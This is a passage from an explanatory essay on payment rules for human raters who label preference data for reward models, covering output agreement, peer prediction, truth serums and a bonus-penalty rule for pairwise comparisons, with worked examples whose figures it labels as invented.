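For preference labels, the bar corresponds to how much better the shorter response must be before a rater says so. If raters start with even a slight lean towards length, those with borderline impressions are the first to gain by switching to the longer response. Each switch makes "longer" a safer answer for the next rater. This can happen even if all the raters start out honest, and the early switches are on pairs they find close anyway.

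The result assumes that raters calculate their best reply, and it depends on how their impressions are distributed. Some distributions with several peaks have a stable, informative bar. Experiments are needed to find out whether people paid by the match actually drift like this. The analysis does show that a developer can miss the problem completely by checking only the two-answer condition, which is that raters think agreement more likely than not.

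### What both raters know

Output agreement gives Ana a reason to say "longer" because she and Ben can both see length, and each knows that the other can. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, generalize this in a theorem. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If Ana and Ben can both tell dogs from other animals, but only Ana can recognise a dachshund, then it is common knowledge that a photo of a dachshund shows a dog, but not that it shows a dachshund.

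Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that their common knowledge supports. Common knowledge is by definition the same for both players, so if both answer from it, their answers always match, and either would lose money by giving a different one. In their example, a player recognises the bird in a photo as a woodcock but types "bird", because her partner may not know the species. In the running example, Ana and Ben have common knowledge of the two lengths and the 80% base rate, which support the answer "longer". In this equilibrium, both give that answer and ignore what they learned from reading, because it is private.

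The theorem shows what output agreement guarantees when the developer assumes nothing about what raters know. Honesty can still be an equilibrium where raters' beliefs happen to allow it, as with the wedding emails. A second theorem shows that no other payment rule can guarantee more without assumptions about what raters know. Suppose one rater can tell woodcocks from snipe and the other cannot. The second rater's reports are the same for both birds, so a payment based on the two raters' reports cannot depend on whether the first named the right one. To guarantee more, a developer has to assume something about how raters' information is related.

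Raters may not even reach the answer that common knowledge supports. Waggoner and Chen construct a case in which two players reason their way to a worse answer. In a version adapted to preference data, two raters, Ana and Ben, compare a fluent response A with a plain response B. A has no error in 40% of pairs, a subtle error in 35%, and a glaring error in 25%. A is better when it has no error, and B is better otherwise. Ana, an expert, catches every error but can't tell which ones a layman would notice. Ben catches only the glaring errors.

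Suppose Ben starts by answering honestly. If he notices no error, he says A, because A is better with probability 40/75, or 53%. When Ana finds an error, she knows that B is better, but the error is subtle with probability 35/60, or 58%, in which case Ben will say A. She therefore says A to match him, and since she also says A when there is no error, she now says A every time. Ben works this out and says A too, even when the error is glaring and he is certain that B is better. They agree on every pair and are wrong on 60% of them, although common knowledge alone would have supported B.

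This failure depends on the kind of question. Waggoner and Chen show that when players report an average, such as expected snowfall, the same back-and-forth reasoning can be made to settle on the common-knowledge answer. It is not guaranteed to do so when players name the most likely of several answers, which is the kind of question raters face when they choose between two responses.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that uninformative equilibria, such as both raters always choosing the left email, are virtually unavoidable under any payment rule that has no answer key. If the raters ignore the responses, the payment rule defines an ordinary game with a table of payoffs, which has an equilibrium under very weak conditions. That equilibrium survives when the raters read the responses. If Ben's report doesn't depend on what he read, Ana can't predict his report from what she read, so she can't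 gain by using it. A better rule can make such equilibria pay less than honesty, as corrections for chance agreement aim to do, but it can't eliminate them.

### Generic words in the ESP game

The largest early trial of output agreement was the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish released to collect labels for images on the web. The game showed the same picture to two strangers paired at random, who typed words until they had one in common, and that word became a label. Each pair had two and a half minutes for 15 images. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played, producing more than 50 million labels, and Google ran its own version. Players earned points but no money, so the game is an imperfect guide to how paid raters behave.

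*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) examined the labels from Google's version of the game and found many that were true but uninformative. Of 496 images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man". Once players had agreed on a word, the game barred later pairs from using it, and over 10% of the barred words were colours. A player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", since "tree", "leaves" and "green" are all more likely to match.

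To measure how predictable the labels were, the researchers wrote a program that played without seeing the images. It used only the off-limits words and statistics on which labels tend to occur together. Given "car" and "suv", for instance, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". It matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 that had at least one off-limits word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the rest. The off-limits words accounted for most of its matches, as length does for Ana and Ben. However, the program could try several words per image, and only 17% of the words it entered produced a match, so the 69% overstates how easy it would be to match with a single guess.

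Players did have more specific words to offer. The researchers measured, in bits, how surprising each suggestion was given the words already listed. Each extra bit means a word is half as likely. A player's first suggestion averaged 8.7 bits and the fifth and later ones averaged 11.7, which makes the later words about an eighth as likely. The game usually stopped before players got that far, because an obvious word had already matched.

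*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) explains why. In its model, a player first decides whether to think only of common words or to search her whole vocabulary, and then chooses the order in which to type them. If every match is worth the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to think only of common words and type the most common first. Sticking to common words is a player's best reply even when her partner searches her whole vocabulary. If players instead care most about matching on rare words, typing the rarest first becomes an equilibrium, and under further conditions on the scoring, so does searching the whole vocabulary. Google awarded between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a label was, but Robertson and colleagues judged the difference too small. Their program chose the same first word 95% of the time whether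 it played for points or for matches.

The ESP data alone can't show that the scoring caused the generic labels, because people might type "tree" first without any incentive. Experiments in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels* (Sontuoso and Bhatia, 2021) suggest that habit plays a large part. People who were only asked to pick a word from a list chose the most common one about as often as people paid to match a partner. But people paid to avoid a match chose it less often, so incentives do affect the choice. In games with both American and British participants, players relied less on word frequency when they knew their partner lived in the other country. In preference data, too, some raters may choose the longer response because they like it rather than to match other raters, and a developer can't identify them from their labels.

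### The case for matching pay

The main attraction of output agreement is that it can produce true labels that nobody has to check, as the ESP game did for millions of images. Even the game's generic labels were true. Waggoner and Chen list the method's practical advantages over more elaborate rules: the designer assumes nothing about what players know, the payment is easy to explain, and almost any kind of answer will do. For example, two people could transcribe the same thirty-second recording and earn more the fewer edits it takes to turn one transcript into the other. Raters can easily understand a dollar for a match, but they may well ignore a formula that makes their pay the product of two determinants.

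Matching pay can also reward effort. With the wedding emails, where raters were right 80% of the time, those who read carefully earned 18 cents more than they would have by tossing a coin. The gain is 32 cents when raters are right 90% of the time and 8 cents when they are right 70% of the time, so the incentive is weakest on the hard pairs, where care matters most.

Witkowski, Bachrach, Key and Parkes studied how to strengthen it in *Dwelling on the Negative* (2013). In their model, raters of differing ability rank two objects and can make an effort to find out which is better. They gain money for agreeing with a peer and may lose money for disagreeing. Suppose it takes 9 cents to make up for a rater's effort in reading a pair and, as with the wedding emails, she matches a careful peer with probability 0.68 if she reads and 0.5 if she guesses.

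Without a penalty, a match must pay at least 50 cents to make reading worthwhile, because 0.18 × 50 = 9. A careful rater then earns 34 cents a pair on average and a guesser 25. Now suppose a match pays 25 cents and a mismatch costs 25. The difference between matching and not matching is still 50 cents, so the incentive to read is the same, but the careful rater earns 0.68 × 25 − 0.32 × 25 = 9 cents, just enough to cover her effort, and the guesser earns nothing. A less able rater who is right only 60% of the time matches 56% of the time, earns 3 cents for 9 cents' worth of work, and does better to stay away. In general, if a rater is right with probability q and her peers with probability Q, a stake of s in each direction earns her

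s × (2q − 1) × (2Q − 1)

The developer can choose s so that this just compensates the least able rater it wants for the effort of reading. Raters then screen themselves without an entrance test.

In practice the penalty has to be a real loss. If the developer adds a base fee of 25 cents so that nobody owes money, the payments become 50 cents for a match and nothing for a mismatch. This restores the original scheme, in which guessers earn 25 cents a pair on average.

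The more serious limitation is that Witkowski and colleagues assume an objectively correct ranking. In their model, a rater's ability is her probability of finding that ranking, so a rater who often disagrees with able peers must be less able. That follows when the question is which of two proofs is valid, but not when it is which condolence letter is kinder and people's tastes differ. Suppose 65% of raters prefer a warm letter, 35% prefer a restrained one, and everyone reads both carefully. Under the 25-cent scheme, an honest rater who prefers restraint matches 35% of the time and loses an average of 7.5 cents a pair before counting her effort. She will either report the majority's taste or leave, as if she were incompetent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether labels are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. A penalty for disagreement can't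 help establish this, because a rater loses money for a considered minority view just as she does for misreading the question.

### How switched labels exaggerate reward scores

If the raters who prefer the restrained letter leave or switch, the reward model learns from the labels that remain. With honest labels, a Bradley-Terry model fits the 65/35 split by setting the gap between the two scores to ln(65/35) = 0.62. If half of the minority switch to match the majority, the labels split 82.5 to 17.5 and the fitted gap rises to ln(82.5/17.5) = 1.55. The gap is now two and a half times as large, although no one's taste has changed. These figures, like those in the table, are calculated from invented splits, not measured from a real dataset.

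| True split | Gap from honest labels | Gap if half the minority switches |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 1.24 |
| 65/35 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

The distortion is greatest where people are most evenly divided. With honest labels, the gap for a 90/10 split is eleven times the gap for a 55/45 split. After the switching, it is only 2.4 times as large. The reward model can no longer distinguish a near tie from a fairly clear preference.

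Larger gaps matter because the language model can raise its score by giving up one quality for another. Suppose a factual error lowers a letter's score by 1 point. If warmth adds 0.62 points, an accurate, restrained letter scores higher than a warm one with an error. If warmth adds 1.55 points, the warm letter scores higher despite the error, and training pushes the model towards writing it.

This calculation assumes that raters who switch know which side the majority is on. In the running example they guess from length, and they guess wrong in 20% of pairs. On those pairs, 70% of honest raters would say "shorter", and the reward model would score the shorter response 0.85 above the longer one. If half of those raters say "longer" instead, only 35% of the labels favour the shorter response, and the reward model scores it 0.62 below the longer one.

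## Payments that subtract chance agreement

Two raters who answer "longer" on every pair always match, but they would match just as often if they were looking at different pairs. Several payment rules use this to tell empty agreement from informed agreement without an answer key. The first peer prediction rule used a different method, which required the developer to know a great deal about the raters.

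### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their rule treats Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's. In the running example, the longer response is better in 80% of pairs and careful raters are right 70% of the time, so Ben has a 44.7% chance of favouring the shorter response if Ana does, and a 33.9% chance if she favours the longer one. A developer who knows both figures can convert Ana's report into the matching forecast and pay her for how well it predicts Ben's report.

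The payment comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe. A simple version pays $1 minus the squared error. If Ana has judged the shorter response better, she expects 75.3 cents from saying so and 74.1 cents from saying "longer", so honesty is now her best reply, but only by about a cent.

Raters need only give their answers, but Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* that the rule assumes all raters judge in the same statistical way and that the developer knows their beliefs about how judgments arise. A developer collecting labels on a new model's responses is unlikely to have this information. The rule also has uninformative equilibria that pay well. If both raters always say "longer", each earns 88.5 cents a pair, compared with an average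 of 76.7 cents for answering honestly.

### Subtracting a match on unrelated pairs

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) replaces this prior knowledge with raters' reports on other pairs. In the smallest version of the rule, Ana judges pairs 1 and 2, and Ben judges pairs 1 and 3. Neither knows which pair they share.

- If their reports on pair 1 match, each gains $1.
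- If Ana's report on pair 2 matches Ben's report on pair 3, each loses $1.

Pairs 2 and 3 are unrelated, so matches between them show how often the two raters agree by chance. Ana's average payment is therefore

P(match on the same pair) − P(match on unrelated pairs)

Suppose the developer codes each report as "longer" or "shorter". Raters who always say "longer" match on both shared and unrelated pairs, so they earn nothing. Honest raters match on 58% of shared pairs. Each says "longer" 62% of the time, so they match on unrelated pairs with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.529. They therefore earn 0.58 − 0.529 = 0.051, or about 5 cents a pair. These figures come from applying the rule to the invented running example, not from Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper.

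| Ana's strategy | Ben reports honestly | Ben always says "longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 5.1 cents | 0 |
| Always says "longer" | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on how the developer codes the choices. If the developer recorded "left" and "right" instead and shuffled the order, raters who always chose the longer response would produce a mix of lefts and rights. They would still match on every shared pair but only half the time on unrelated pairs, so the subtraction would no longer cancel their earnings.

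The rule also helps honest dissenters, who under plain matching could earn more by lying. The effect is easiest to see in a variant that Kamble and colleagues describe, which compares Ana's report on a pair with one rater's report on the same pair and another rater's report on a different pair. When Ana judges the shorter response better, a peer agrees with probability 0.447, but a report on an unrelated pair is "shorter" with probability only 0.38. She therefore gains 0.447 − 0.38 = 0.067 on average by reporting honestly, and loses 0.62 − 0.553 = 0.067 on average by saying "longer". In Dasgupta and Ghosh's version, each of Ana's reports counts equally often towards a reward and a penalty, so she faces the same incentive over a whole batch.

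For two answers, the average payment for honesty reduces to a short formula. If the longer response is better in a share π of pairs, and Ana and Ben are right with probability p and q, each earns

2π(1 − π)(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The payment is zero if either rater guesses, because 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and it grows with both raters' accuracy. It also shrinks towards zero as π approaches 0 or 1, when careful reading can reveal little more.

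Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium if every careful rater is right more than half the time and the developer assigns peers so that no pair of responses predictably gets worse peers than another. If raters also can't tell pairs apart before reading them, no other equilibrium pays more. An equilibrium in which everyone reads carefully and then reports the opposite pays the same, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky. The developer asks raters only for their answers and doesn't need to know how accurate the raters are.

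Any payment rule without an answer key has equilibria in which nobody reads, but under this rule raters earn nothing in them. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters who always read and report honestly can eliminate these equilibria, even if the developer doesn't know who the trusted raters are. If Ana has any chance of being compared with one of them, she can earn a positive amount by reading, even if everyone else guesses.

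That result depends on how large the stakes can be. Suppose Ana has a 1% chance of meeting a trusted rater who is right 70% of the time. Reading earns her 1% of 5.1 cents. If everyone else guesses and the effort of reading costs her 9 cents, a match would have to pay about $176 to make reading worthwhile. At that stake, each rater would earn $9 a pair once all of them were reading.

### Answers with more than two grades

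NVIDIA's raters graded how much better one response was than the other, and exact matching works less well with such scales. The table below uses an invented three-grade scale. It shows, in percentage points, how much more often two honest raters would give each combination of answers when rating the same pair of responses than when rating unrelated pairs.

| Ana's view | Ben: A much better | Ben: A slightly better | Ben: B better |
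|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | +6 | +1 | −7 |
| A slightly better | +1 | +3 | −4 |
| B better | −7 | −4 | +11 |

If the developer pays only for exact matches and subtracts matches on unrelated pairs, honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal entries, which is 20 cents. But Ana and Ben could earn 22 cents by both saying "A much better" whenever they prefer A at all, because they would also collect the two entries of +1. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but it no longer pays the most.

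*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) solves this with a rule called correlated agreement, which counts two answers as agreeing whenever their entry in such a table is positive. "Much better" and "slightly better" now count as agreement, so honest raters earn the full 22 cents. No other strategy can earn more, because honest raters collect all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. A rater who always gives the same answer collects whole rows or columns, each of which adds up to zero.

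Under this guarantee, called informed truthfulness, no strategy pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the private signal pays strictly less. But other strategies may pay the same as honesty. In the table, "much better" and "slightly better" count as agreeing with exactly the same answers, so a rater who merges them loses nothing. The rule rewards her for working out which response is better, but not for reporting by how much. On a five-grade scale where each grade counts as agreeing with itself and its neighbours, no two grades agree with exactly the same set of grades, so merging them lowers her pay. With only two answers, correlated agreement is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

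To see how often this matters, Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. Exact matching was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five. Under correlated agreement, merging grades would not lower a student's expected payment on roughly half of the questions. These figures are approximate because the researchers treated the students' reported grades as their true judgments.

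Raters again give only their answers. The developer has to know which entries are positive, and these must be the same for every pair of raters. If it doesn't know, it can split the items in two and use the reports on each half to decide which answers count as agreeing on the other half. This protects honesty only approximately, and the number of items needed for the proof grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. For the same margin of error, six grades would require 27 times as many items as two.

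### Paying more for rarer answers

The peer truth serum, after which Faltings and colleagues named their paper, still pays raters for simple matches but pays more for matches on rarer answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, give the payment for a match on answer x as 1/R(x), where R(x) is how often raters give that answer overall. In the running example, a match on "longer" pays $1/0.62 = $1.61 and a match on "shorter" pays $1/0.38 = $2.63.

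When Ana judges the shorter response better, she expects 0.447 × $2.63 = $1.18 from saying so and 0.553 × $1.61 = 89 cents from saying "longer". When she judges the longer response better, honesty earns $1.07 and lying 89 cents. In general, the rule makes honesty the best reply if

Pr[x | x] > Pr[x | y] for every other answer y

This means that Ben is more likely to have seen x if Ana saw x than if she saw anything else. Plain matching requires x to be Ben's most likely answer, which is false when Ana dissents. Here, Ben only has to be more likely to dissent when Ana does than when she doesn't. With two answers, that is true whenever raters' judgments are positively correlated.

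The simple formula assumes that everyone knows R in advance, which leaves it open to collusion. If the developer fixes the prizes at $1.61 and $2.63, two raters who always say "shorter" earn $2.63 a pair. Kamble and colleagues propose estimating popularity from other raters' reports on many similar items. If everyone says "shorter", the answer's popularity rises to 100% and its prize falls to $1, less than the $1.11 that honest raters earn on average.

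For more than two answers, they offer a version that divides the payment by the square root of how often two raters both give that answer. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium when there are enough items and all raters judge in the same statistical way. When raters differ, they prove it only for two answers, and only if every rater is more likely to give an answer when it is right than when it is wrong. This condition is weaker than requiring raters to be right more than half the time. For example, most people may wrongly think that Chicago is the capital of Illinois, but more people say Springfield than would if Springfield weren't the capital.

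Differences in taste can break even this weaker condition. In an example from Kamble and colleagues, one viewer likes action films and another likes dramas. When the action fan enjoys a film and the drama fan dislikes it, both draw the same conclusion about what everyone else will say. A payment rule that uses only their ratings and pays the action fan more for saying "good" must therefore also pay the drama fan more for saying "good", which would be a lie.

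The condolence letters raise the same problem. Suppose 65% of raters always prefer the warmer letter and 35% the more restrained one, and that the warmer letter is the longer one in half of the pairs. If reports are coded as "longer" or "shorter", Ana, who prefers restraint, matches a peer on 35% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated pairs, so she loses 15 cents a pair under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. She would earn 15 cents a pair by reporting the majority's taste. If the developer coded the reports as "warm" or "restrained" instead, Ana would always give the same answer and earn nothing on average, as would everyone else. She could then report honestly without losing money, but the payments would give raters no reason to read the letters.

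### Asking raters what others will say

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each rater says which response is better and predicts what share of raters will give each answer. The method does not require a batch of similar items or a developer who knows the raters' beliefs. The payment has two parts.

1. The developer compares the actual share of raters who gave an answer with the average prediction of that share. Each rater who gave the answer scores ln(actual share / average prediction). The average here is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted, or "surprisingly common", score above zero.
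2. The developer scores each rater's prediction by how close it came to the actual shares. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less, so raters have a reason to predict honestly.

Suppose a large crowd judges a pair from the running example. Raters who prefer the shorter response predict that 44.7% of the crowd will say "shorter", while those who prefer the longer one predict 33.9%. The first part of the payment then works out as follows.

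| Which response is better | Share saying "shorter" | Average prediction | Score for "shorter" | Score for "longer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 70% | 41% | 0.53 | −0.66 |
| Longer | 30% | 37% | −0.20 | 0.11 |

Ana has judged the shorter response better. As before, she knows she is right in only 14 of 38 such cases. She expects (14 × 0.53 − 24 × 0.20) / 38 = 0.07 from saying "shorter" and (−14 × 0.66 + 24 × 0.11) / 38 = −0.17 from saying "longer". She thinks "longer" will probably win the vote, but everyone else expects that too, so it is unlikely to be surprisingly common. Her own view is evidence that "shorter" is more popular than others predict.

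Prelec's rule assumes that all raters start from the same beliefs. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, it makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium only as the number of raters on each item grows without limit. Preference datasets typically have one to five raters per pair. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012, but raters can earn the maximum payment by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues expect rules that ask only for answers to have a better chance of adoption than rules that also ask for beliefs, because forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

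### When pairs are not interchangeable

Rules that subtract chance agreement assume that a rater can't tell pairs apart before reading the responses. That is plausible when students grade anonymous answers to one exam question, but a preference dataset may mix poems, tax questions and code.

Suppose half the prompts ask for a story, where the longer response is better 80% of the time, and half ask for a fact, where the shorter one is better 80% of the time. Honest raters match on 58% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 8 cents. If Ana always picks the longer response for stories and the shorter one for facts, she matches an honest Ben on 62% of shared pairs and still 50% of unrelated ones, so she earns 12 cents without reading a response. If Ben does the same, each earns 50 cents.

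The developer can fix this by drawing the unrelated pairs from the same type of prompt. Honest raters then earn 5.1 cents again, and raters who follow the prompt type earn nothing. But this only works for types that the developer has thought to separate.

Differences in difficulty are harder to handle. If careful raters are right 90% of the time on easy pairs and 55% on hard ones, and the longer response is better in 80% of both, the formula pays 20 cents for reading an easy pair and 0.3 cents for a hard one. A rater who can spot hard pairs at a glance will skip them, even if the developer compares hard pairs only with each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge this incentive but leave it as an open problem. It is a serious limitation for reward models because a developer presumably learns most from careful labels on pairs that a quick look can't settle.

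### Small rewards and large noise

An average reward of 5 cents can be hard to notice when each payment swings between −$1 and $1. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a constant to avoid negative payments. If the developer adds $1 to every payment, someone who never reads earns an average of $1.00 a pair and a careful reader earns $1.05. If the developer then scales the payments down so that the careful reader earns 50 cents, reading earns only 2.4 cents more than not reading. For a rater whose effort costs 9 cents, a match would have to be worth $1.76, and the developer would pay an average of $1.85 per label.

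Luck also makes the reward hard to notice. With a fresh unrelated pair for each comparison, the payment for a single pair has a standard deviation of about 68 cents, 13 times its average. Over 100 pairs, a careful, honest rater earns $5.12 on average before any constant, but about one in five would finish below zero. A careful rater would outearn someone who always said "longer" only about two times in three. Her average total would be two standard deviations above zero only after roughly 700 pairs. Raters who tried both strategies for an afternoon could easily conclude that reading the responses doesn't earn them more.

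A developer can make the penalty less noisy by averaging over many unrelated pairs instead of drawing one. The average reward for reading stays at 5 cents.

### Raters who care about risk

The guarantees for all these rules concern average payments, so they assume raters are risk neutral, meaning they value a sure dollar the same as an even chance of two. Zhang and colleagues show how the guarantees can fail when raters are not. In one of their examples, Ana and Ben judge the same two pairs, and the developer uses each pair once for the reward and once for the penalty. With the running example's figures, an honest Ana has a 14% chance of gaining $1 and a 9% chance of losing $1, and otherwise gets nothing. If she always says "longer", the rewards and penalties always cancel, so she gets nothing. She will prefer this if losing a dollar bothers her more than 1.6 times as much as winning one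 pleases her, even if reading takes no effort.

The peer truth serum has the opposite problem with raters who want a large prize. Ana wins the $2.63 for matching on "shorter" in 17% of pairs if she answers honestly, but in 38% if she says "shorter" every time.

Risk also matters when developers use scores to decide whom to keep. A rater close to the cutoff cares about her chance of passing, not her average score. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger standard called stochastic dominance truthfulness. It requires that, if her peer is honest, a rater who tells the truth is at least as likely to meet any score threshold as she would be with any other strategy. Honesty is then a best reply for anyone who prefers higher scores, whatever their attitude to risk.

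One way to meet this standard is to pay raters by lottery. The developer converts scores between −1 and 1 into chances between 0 and 100% of winning a fixed prize. Since a rater either wins or doesn't, everyone who wants the prize wants the highest chance of winning it, and honesty provides that. Miller and colleagues had already suggested lotteries for raters who dislike risk. However, lotteries add noise. Replacing a match rate over 100 pairs with one lottery makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, measured as the gain from effort divided by the standard deviation. Splitting the pairs into groups and running a lottery for each recovers part of the loss. With two possible answers, correlated agreement can meet the standard without lotteries, as long as the developer never uses a pair twice.

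Zhang and colleagues' own rule, enforced agreement, avoids penalties by setting a quota for each answer. Suppose the quota for 100 pairs is 62 "longer" and 38 "shorter". If Ana says "longer" every time, the developer picks 38 of her reports at random and changes them to "shorter" for scoring. She then matches an honest Ben about 53 times, compared with about 58 if she is honest. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule meets their standard for any quota if there are two answers and raters' judgments are positively correlated. With three answers, the proof requires much stronger assumptions.

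In simulations based on two real labelling datasets, enforced agreement was the most sensitive two-answer rule that met the standard, except when both answers were about equally common. It also needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort when the developer paid raters by rank. The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions, so these results compare the rules' statistical properties and don't show how people would respond to the rules.

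The stronger standard applies only when the other rater is honest, and enforced agreement can bring back the incentive to collude. If Ben says "longer" on all 100 pairs and the developer adjusts only Ana's reports, she matches him 62 times whatever she does, more than the 58 times she would if both were honest. An even quota of 50 and 50 removes this advantage, because collusion then produces 50 matches and honesty about 54. But when Ben is honest, the even quota also reduces what Ana gains by reading, from about five matches to four.

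## Payment rules for pairwise comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts matches on unrelated pairs, but pairs drawn from the same set of responses are related. Suppose the developer generates a third email, C, turning down the wedding invitation, and Ana prefers A to B. This suggests that A is strong and B is weak, so she should also expect other raters to prefer A to C and C to B. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three comparisons are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce.

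If the developer penalised Ana for matching a rater who compares A with C, an honest preference for A would make the penalty more likely. A developer with thousands of prompts can take the unrelated pair from another prompt instead, but not when raters compare one fixed set of responses. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a rule that sets payment using the links between pairs.

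### Strong stochastic transitivity

Write P(A > B) for the probability that a rater prefers A to B. Judgments satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if, whenever P(A > B) and P(B > C) are both above 1/2,

P(A > C) > max{P(A > B), P(B > C)}

If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more reliably than A beats B or B beats C. A weaker version of this condition requires only that A usually beats C.

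The Bradley-Terry formula satisfies the strong version. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then both score gaps are positive, and they add up to the gap between A and C:

r(A) − r(C) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C))

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a larger gap into a higher probability. If each smaller gap is 1, raters prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. A developer who trains a Bradley-Terry reward model has therefore already assumed strong stochastic transitivity.

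### The bonus-penalty rule

Three raters each judge one pair. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. The developer records +1 if a rater prefers the first email named and −1 if she prefers the second. Ana's payment in dollars is

(Ana's report × Ben's report) − (Ana's report × Cara's report)

The rater gets a bonus for matching Ben's answer and a penalty for matching Cara's.

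| Ben's and Cara's answers | Implied order of A and B | Ana says A | Ana says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats B but loses to A | A is better | +$2 | −$2 |
| C beats A but loses to B | B is better | −$2 | +$2 |
| C beats both or loses to both | None | 0 | 0 |

Ana gains if her answer agrees with the order her peers' answers imply, and loses if it completes a cycle. Chen and colleagues show that, when her peers are honest, the answer that pays her most on average is also the one most likely to make the three answers consistent with a ranking.

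Suppose all six rankings of the emails are equally likely, and careful raters are right 70% of the time when comparing emails next to each other in the ranking and 90% of the time when comparing the best with the worst. These accuracies are invented, and the payments below are calculated from them, not taken from the paper. If A is better than B, C can rank above both, between them, or below both.

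| True ranking, best first | Ana says A | Ben says C | Cara says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| A, C, B | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| A, B, C | 70% | 30% | 10% |

Ben is more likely than Cara to choose C in every row, because he compares it with the weaker email. If Ana is honest, she matches Ben 58% of the time and Cara 42% of the time, averaged over all six rankings, including the three in which B is better. Her average payment is $2 × (0.58 − 0.42), or 32 cents.

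| Strategies | Ana's average payment |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 32 cents |
| Ana always gives the same answer, others are honest | 0 |
| Everyone always gives the same answer | 0 |
| Ana reverses her answers, others are honest | −32 cents |
| Everyone reverses their answers | 32 cents |

If Ana answers honestly, she wins $2 on 29% of her comparisons, loses $2 on 13% and gets nothing on the rest. Whether money changes hands depends only on whether Ben's and Cara's answers imply an order, so her report affects only whether she wins or loses. On a single comparison, honesty therefore gives her a better chance of winning and a smaller chance of losing than lying would, so she should prefer it even if she dislikes risk. This meets the standard of stochastic dominance that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

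### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The general proof follows the same steps as the example. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that, wherever C falls in the ranking, it does better against the weaker of A and B than against the stronger. Ana doesn't know which is weaker, but if she prefers A, she should put more weight on the rankings in which A is better. As long as neither email was the favourite in advance, this leaves her with

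P(Ben says C | Ana prefers A) > P(Cara says C | Ana prefers A)

and the reverse inequality if she prefers B. Chen and colleagues call this property uniform dominance. It means that Ana's honest report is always more likely to match Ben's than Cara's, so a lie lowers her expected payment.

In their theorem, Chen and colleagues also compare honesty with other equilibria in which all raters follow the same strategy. If raters ignore what they read, the bonus and penalty cancel on average. A rater will mix honest reports with lies only if she expects the same payment from both, which happens only when her peers' reports carry no information. The only other such equilibrium is for everyone to reverse their answers, which pays the same as honesty. They cite an earlier proof that no payment rule can make honesty pay more than this kind of relabelling unless the distribution of raters' judgments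 is known in advance. Raters could conceivably earn more by following different strategies from one another, but this would take complex coordination.

The theorem requires at least three raters and what Chen and colleagues call an admissible assignment, in which raters who compare a pair of responses also compare each of the two with some third response. The same rater need not make all three comparisons. With only three responses, every pair must be compared. A developer can make any list of pairs admissible by choosing a third response for each pair and adding the missing comparisons. Chen and colleagues say this makes the list at most six times as long, but they count A against B separately from B against A. If one report can serve for both, the list at most triples.

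No pair needs a second rater. This is an advantage over ordinary matching for datasets such as OpenAI's summary comparisons, where most pairs went to one person.

Chen and colleagues prove that any payment based on the three reports that makes honesty strictly best under uniform dominance must be a multiple of their formula, plus an amount that Ana's report cannot affect. The added amount can prevent negative payments. Adding a flat $2 would give honest raters $2.32 on average and random clickers $2. If the developer instead adds $2 only when Ben's and Cara's answers imply an order, Ana gets $4 for agreeing with that order and nothing otherwise. She then averages $1.16 if she is honest and 84 cents if she clicks at random while the others are honest. Honesty still earns her 32 cents more, but the developer pays honest raters half as much as with the flat $2.

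### When the best and worst are hard to compare

Strong stochastic transitivity is sufficient but not necessary for the rule to work. The next table applies the rule to other accuracies, again with all six rankings equally likely.

| Accuracy on neighbours | Accuracy on best against worst | Average payment for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 32 cents |
| 70% | 84% (equally spaced Bradley-Terry scores) | 26 cents |
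| 70% | 70% | 11 cents |
| 90% | 60% | −21 cents |

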